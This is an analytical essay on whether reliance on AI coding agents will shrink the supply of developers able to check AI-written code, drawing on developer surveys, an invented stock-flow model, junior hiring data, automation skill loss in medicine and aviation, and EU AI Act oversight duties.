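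Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to find them. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by prompting, of whom a third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background. All three groups were similarly aware of the weaknesses of AI-written code, but less experienced people relied more on prompting again than on debugging by hand, and had more trouble understanding the code when errors arose. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Professionals may overstate how careful they are, but the survey suggests that warning people about AI's mistakes will not get them to check its code well.

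It is harder to show that junior work produced the skill. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) draws on Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's research on apprenticeship, in which newcomers start with simple, low-risk tasks and gradually take on more central ones. A new programmer who fixes a missing `await` in her first month may also learn who wrote the module, how the team tests it and why the function exists, so a classroom exercise would replace only part of what she learns.

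This is a plausible account of how people became senior programmers, but nearly everyone who became one before AI had done junior work, so we can't tell from their careers which parts of that work mattered. Some of it probably taught very little, as with the students who deleted `@Override` and never found the misspelled method name.

### How slowly a shortage would show

A simple model shows how these claims would affect the number of overseers. All its numbers are invented. The number of competent people stays steady when as many join each year as leave, which gives:

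steady pool = entrants per year × share who become competent ÷ yearly exit rate

With 100 entrants a year, a 60 per cent share and 5 per cent of competent people leaving each year, the pool is 100 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200. If the share falls to 30 per cent, the pool eventually shrinks to 600. It gets there slowly, because most of the people in it trained under the old conditions:

next year's pool = 0.95 × this year's pool + 30

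The pool is 1,170 after one year and still about 960 after ten. Half of the eventual loss takes between 13 and 14 years to appear. The table adds two other changes that could shrink the pool:

| Change (starting from 1,200) | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who become competent falls from 60% to 30% | 1,170 | 960 | 820 | 600 |
| Entrants fall from 100 to 80 a year | 1,190 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 960 |
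| Exit rate rises from 5% to 8% | 1,160 | 950 | 830 | 750 |
| All three | 1,130 | 690 | 470 | 300 |

The exit rate can rise without anyone changing jobs, because a senior developer who stops debugging and loses the ability has left the pool, even if she still approves changes every day. For the first ten years, a rise in the exit rate to 8 per cent shrinks the pool as much as halving the share of newcomers who become competent. Keeping experienced people in practice may therefore be as urgent as training beginners.

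In the model, people also become competent as soon as they enter. If it takes them five years instead, the programmers already in training keep the pool at 1,200 for that long, and it is still about 1,060 after ten. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a similar delay, in which a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030 to 2035. Recovery is just as slow. If the share fell to 30 per cent for ten years and then returned to 60, the pool would need more than another decade to get back near 1,200.

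None of this shows how many overseers companies will need. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes tripled. If that happened everywhere and every change still needed a competent reader, work that 1,200 people could just manage before would need 3,600. But if agents became so reliable that only one change in ten needed a reader, 360 people could do the work, and a pool of 600 would be more than enough.

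### What developers say they practise less

Nobody has measured the share of entrants who become competent, but several surveys have asked programmers how AI changes their work. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly professional software engineers, how far 26 statements described them when they programmed with and without AI. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

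| Activity or experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Talking through problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Reviewing other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| Breaking a large problem into parts | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Losing track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

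A debugger pauses a program so that a person can inspect it line by line. People reported using one much less with AI, but said they found and fixed bugs about as much as before. These answers don't show who diagnoses the bugs. People may now do it by reading the code, but someone who tells an agent "the timer doesn't wait" and accepts its repair may also agree that she finds and fixes bugs.

The contrast between working with and without AI was larger among people with at least five years of experience. Of the 14 less experienced people, 12 had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little basis for comparison, and their smaller contrast doesn't mean that AI affects beginners less.

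*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of professional engineers said that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. On average, they reported almost no change in the time they spent debugging. Engineers who answered the survey twice, in October 2024 and April 2025, reported a shift from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. This is some evidence against a rapid loss of practice at checking code. But only about 13 per cent of respondents were juniors, and the survey ended before coding agents were in wide use.

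For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) asked its own staff about their skills, surveying 132 engineers and researchers and interviewing 53 of them. More than half used Claude for debugging every day. Some missed what they used to learn by accident. One explained that debugging a hard problem alone means reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but that this gradually builds a picture of the whole system. Now, the same person said, "Claude can just get you to the problem right away".

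Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what a good answer looked like. They had learned this without AI, and thought a more junior person would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

Other staff weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another thought they learned faster because they could test ideas faster. A senior engineer was sad that juniors brought fewer questions, but believed they now got better answers and learned more quickly. If so, AI may replace some of the teaching that came with junior work, which would weaken the argument's fourth claim.

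The respondents work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers were not anonymous, so they had some reason to sound positive. People with strong opinions were also more likely to reply. Anthropic ran the survey in August 2025, and its staff can now delegate work to much stronger models.

Developers elsewhere have similar worries. *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the technology company Adaptavist. Three in ten said AI was already harming their career progress. Their reasons included a lack of hands-on learning and a "verification tax", presumably the time they spend checking AI output.

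In an Anthropic (2026) survey of Claude users in many occupations, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. People who handed whole tasks over to AI said so as often as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these answers don't rule out skill erosion.

A survey can show that people feel less practised, but not that their skills have declined. A developer who uses a debugger half as often may still find faults just as well, and one who feels she is learning a great deal may fail at the first unfamiliar bug. Developers have misjudged even how much time AI saves them, which is easier to observe than their own skill. Researchers could test for a decline by giving the same developers a new faulty program every year, without AI, and recording how many find the fault, but none of these surveys did so.

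### Why companies hire fewer juniors

People can't learn from junior work if nobody hires them to do it. Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight people who were finishing or had recently finished a degree. The researchers describe a pattern they call absorption, in which seniors do entry-level work with AI instead of passing it to a junior. The eight had not yet entered the workforce, so the direct evidence about companies comes from the six seniors, all recruited through the researchers' own networks. A participant in another interview study, *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), similarly said that "AI builds the code that juniors used to write".

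The hiring figures fit these accounts. Yu and Moon cite a 43 per cent fall in South Korean IT job postings between 2023 and 2024, and say that entry-level jobs made up 4.4 per cent of the remaining postings. For the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment across occupations by how much of their work AI could do. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations had widened to 19 per cent. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths.

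Figures for software developers alone are similar. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent. Yet Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose by 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles. Companies seem to want experienced developers while hiring fewer of the young ones who might eventually replace them.

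Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and distortions left by the pandemic.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for interest rates as the cause. Using American unemployment insurance records, it found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and levelled off afterwards. The rise followed interest rates closely. Once the statistical model allowed exposed occupations to be more sensitive to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

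Unemployment insurance records don't include graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered occupations exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. The insurance records put all computing and mathematical jobs in one group, which could hide a problem specific to junior programmers. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment risk for that group did rise after ChatGPT's launch.

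In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. *You’re (not) Hired*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to changes in monetary policy, but finds no evidence that these changes explain the rapid drop in hiring at the most AI-exposed firms.

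Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, showed in *AI and Coder Employment* that growth in coding jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's launch, and not just because coders worked in struggling industries. But The Decoder notes that the gap between actual and expected employment opened only in mid-2024, and that the slowdown was greatest among firms that write software on contract. Companies could have taken a while to adopt AI, or something else that happened in 2024 could explain the gap.

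Remote work might explain why younger workers fare worse than older ones. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, described by Higher Ed Dive, found that in jobs people can do from home, unemployment rose by one percentage point among younger workers but fell slightly among older ones. One large company seemed reluctant to teach juniors unless they could sit near their colleagues.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, which also found that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment. The paper describes an American study in which junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mostly because they hired fewer juniors rather than because more left.

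Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their figures descriptive, not causal. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the decline, and AI has probably added to it since, but the data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

The cause of a fall in hiring matters less for the supply of overseers than for economic policy, because a graduate who isn't hired misses the same practice whether the reason is expensive borrowing or an agent doing the work. But a fall caused by high interest rates would reverse as rates came down, while one caused by agents might continue as they improved. Hiring is probably not the largest risk. In the invented model, a fall of a fifth in entrants eventually reduces the number of overseers by 240, while halving the share who become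 competent reduces it by 600.

### Skill loss in other occupations

Other occupations have relied on automation for longer or measured its effects more directly. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of doctors in Poland who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they got an AI system that marked suspected adenomas on the screen. The system was available only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

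If the system caused this, it happened fast, and to experienced doctors. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the system. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, for instance if clinics used the system for patients at higher risk. It's also unlikely that the doctors forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. A developer who is used to an agent catching a missing `await` might similarly read code less carefully while still knowing what the keyword does.

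Lenharo reports 2018 research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on a company's accountants, who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The system was not AI and the study covered one group, but the accountants had lost knowledge, not just attention.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan their instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the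 automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

If programming is similar, developers will remember how to write an async function long after they have become poor at working out why one fails. Those who follow what the agent is doing may also keep more of their skill than those who do something unrelated while it works. But Casner and colleagues studied 16 pilots and had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so they couldn't show that anyone had lost an ability.

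All these people had learned their jobs before the automation arrived. The studies are therefore relevant to the exit rate in the model, but provide little evidence about newcomers who never acquire the skill. Newcomers could be worse off, because people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time.

### Whether overseers will need to read code

The shortage may not matter if overseers come to need different skills. Several of Anthropic's engineers compared the shift to agents with earlier changes in programming. Programmers once wrote instructions for a particular machine by hand, but most today can't check the machine code a compiler produces and never need to. On this view, people will specify and design software, and reading code will become a specialist skill.

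AI agents are only partly comparable to compilers. A compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, and millions of people use the same one, so somebody usually notices its mistakes. An agent interprets a request that may be ambiguous and writes new code each time. These differences will matter less if agents become very reliable.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that specification can't replace coding in a junior's training, because a person who can't read, write and debug code can't say precisely enough what "correct" means. This is too strong as a general claim, since a nurse can specify exactly when an alarm should sound without knowing any Python. But some requirements occur only to people who know how programs fail. Anyone could ask for a function that waits a given number of seconds, but it takes some understanding of async code to add that other tasks must keep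 running during the wait, which `time.sleep` would prevent.

The faulty stages that Wang, Wu and colleagues examined suggest that an overseer with modest coding skill could still catch many faults by comparing the specification with the agent's tests.

AI reviewers could also take over some of the checking. They already comment on most changes at the company He and colleagues studied, and they will probably improve. How much they add depends on whether they miss the same faults as the tests. Suppose an agent's tests and an AI reviewer each miss one fault in ten. Only one fault in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but nearly one in ten does if the agent and the reviewer misread the requirement in the same way. Agents have often put the same misreading into their code and their tests, so companies shouldn't assume that a reviewer built on a similar model will make different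 mistakes.

Someone also has to test the AI reviewer, which a company could do by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. A small team could do this for thousands of developers, so AI review might sharply reduce how many skilled people a company needs. But the team would have to be very good, because it would need to invent faults that the reviewer might miss and judge faults that nobody planted.

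If a proof checker accepts a proof that a program meets its specification, nobody has to search the program for violations, however long it is. A person can instead read the specification, which is often much shorter.

But a specification can leave out what matters, as a proof that `nap` always finishes would. Take a function that sorts a list, with this requirement:

every item in the output is at least as large as the one before it

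If the specification for a sorting function only requires the output to be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved important parts correct. Most were where proved code met unproved code, and a few were in the specifications or the checking tools. Proofs greatly reduce how much people have to inspect, but the remaining work requires people who can think of what a specification leaves out.

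### Ways to keep up the supply

Yu and Moon doubt that individuals can solve the problem alone. Students who avoid AI while their classmates use it fall behind on assignments, and seniors and juniors see the situation so differently that neither side corrects it. They call for changes to courses, workplaces and how companies judge juniors.

The obvious change at work is a supervised apprenticeship. Each month, a team could set aside a few real faults for a junior to diagnose before any agent repairs them, and a senior would then discuss the diagnosis with her. This would restore some of the setting that Lave and Wenger thought important, and research on productive failure suggests that an attempt is worthwhile because of the explanation that follows it. Two hours a week is 5 per cent of a senior's time. The harder problem is that a competitor may hire the junior after the company has paid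 to train her. Public money or a levy on all employers would spread the cost.

Practicing without AI takes fewer resources and mainly helps people who already have the skill. One of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solves a problem alone to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly solve it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Pilots also have to pass regular checks in which an examiner watches them deal with failures, whereas a developer can go for years without anyone testing whether she can still debug.

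Whether people keep checking code depends partly on pay. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, points to translators, many of whom now correct machine translations instead of writing their own. Clients pay less for this, although finding an error in fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch. Rajpal argues that freelance programmers face the same treatment, and that the hours they spend on repairs no longer build the skills they used to sell. Rajpal is reasoning from precedent and does not measure anyone's skill. But if checking becomes badly paid work with no prospect of advancement, good programmers will avoid it.

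| Remedy | What it would change in the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised apprenticeships | More entrants, and a larger share who become competent | Competitors can hire the people a company has trained |
| Regular practice without AI | Fewer experienced people lose the skill | Easy to drop before a deadline |
| Teaching specification alongside coding | A larger share become competent | Nobody has tested its long-term effects |
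| Better pay for checking | Fewer people leave | Clients see checking as unskilled work |
| Regular tests of fault-finding | Nothing directly, but a decline would show earlier | A test may not resemble the faults that matter |

No one has tried any of these remedies on working developers and measured their skill years later. Regular tests of developers' skill would probably be the best place to start, even though they don't train anyone. In the model, the number of overseers falls so slowly at first that a company could easily blame the decline on chance or a few retirements. With a yearly test, the company would learn much sooner whether its newer developers were becoming competent and whether the apprenticeships and practice were worth paying for.

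### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal duty of competence, but it applies to few of the people who check AI-written code. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Article 14 will require providers to design the systems so that these people can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

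High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, and AI used as a safety component in some products and infrastructure. Ordinary software development is not on the list. These articles therefore don't require a company to employ anyone who can debug a booking website written by its coding agent.

Even for high-risk systems, the duty concerns people who oversee the system in use. If an agent writes part of a program that ranks job applicants, Article 26 covers the recruiter who relies on the ranking. The company that builds the program must separately test it and have procedures for verifying its design, but the Act doesn't say that someone who can find faults in the code must read it.

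As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the Act also asked providers and users of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". But a developer can know a lot about how language models work and what risks they carry and still not see why `nap` returns immediately.

The Act also doesn't set a test of competence. An employer could formally meet the duty with a short course, and a regulator would have trouble showing that an overseer who took it couldn't do the job. Aviation rules are more demanding because they require pilots to demonstrate their skills repeatedly. A similar rule for software would need an agreed way to measure whether someone can find faults the verifiers missed.
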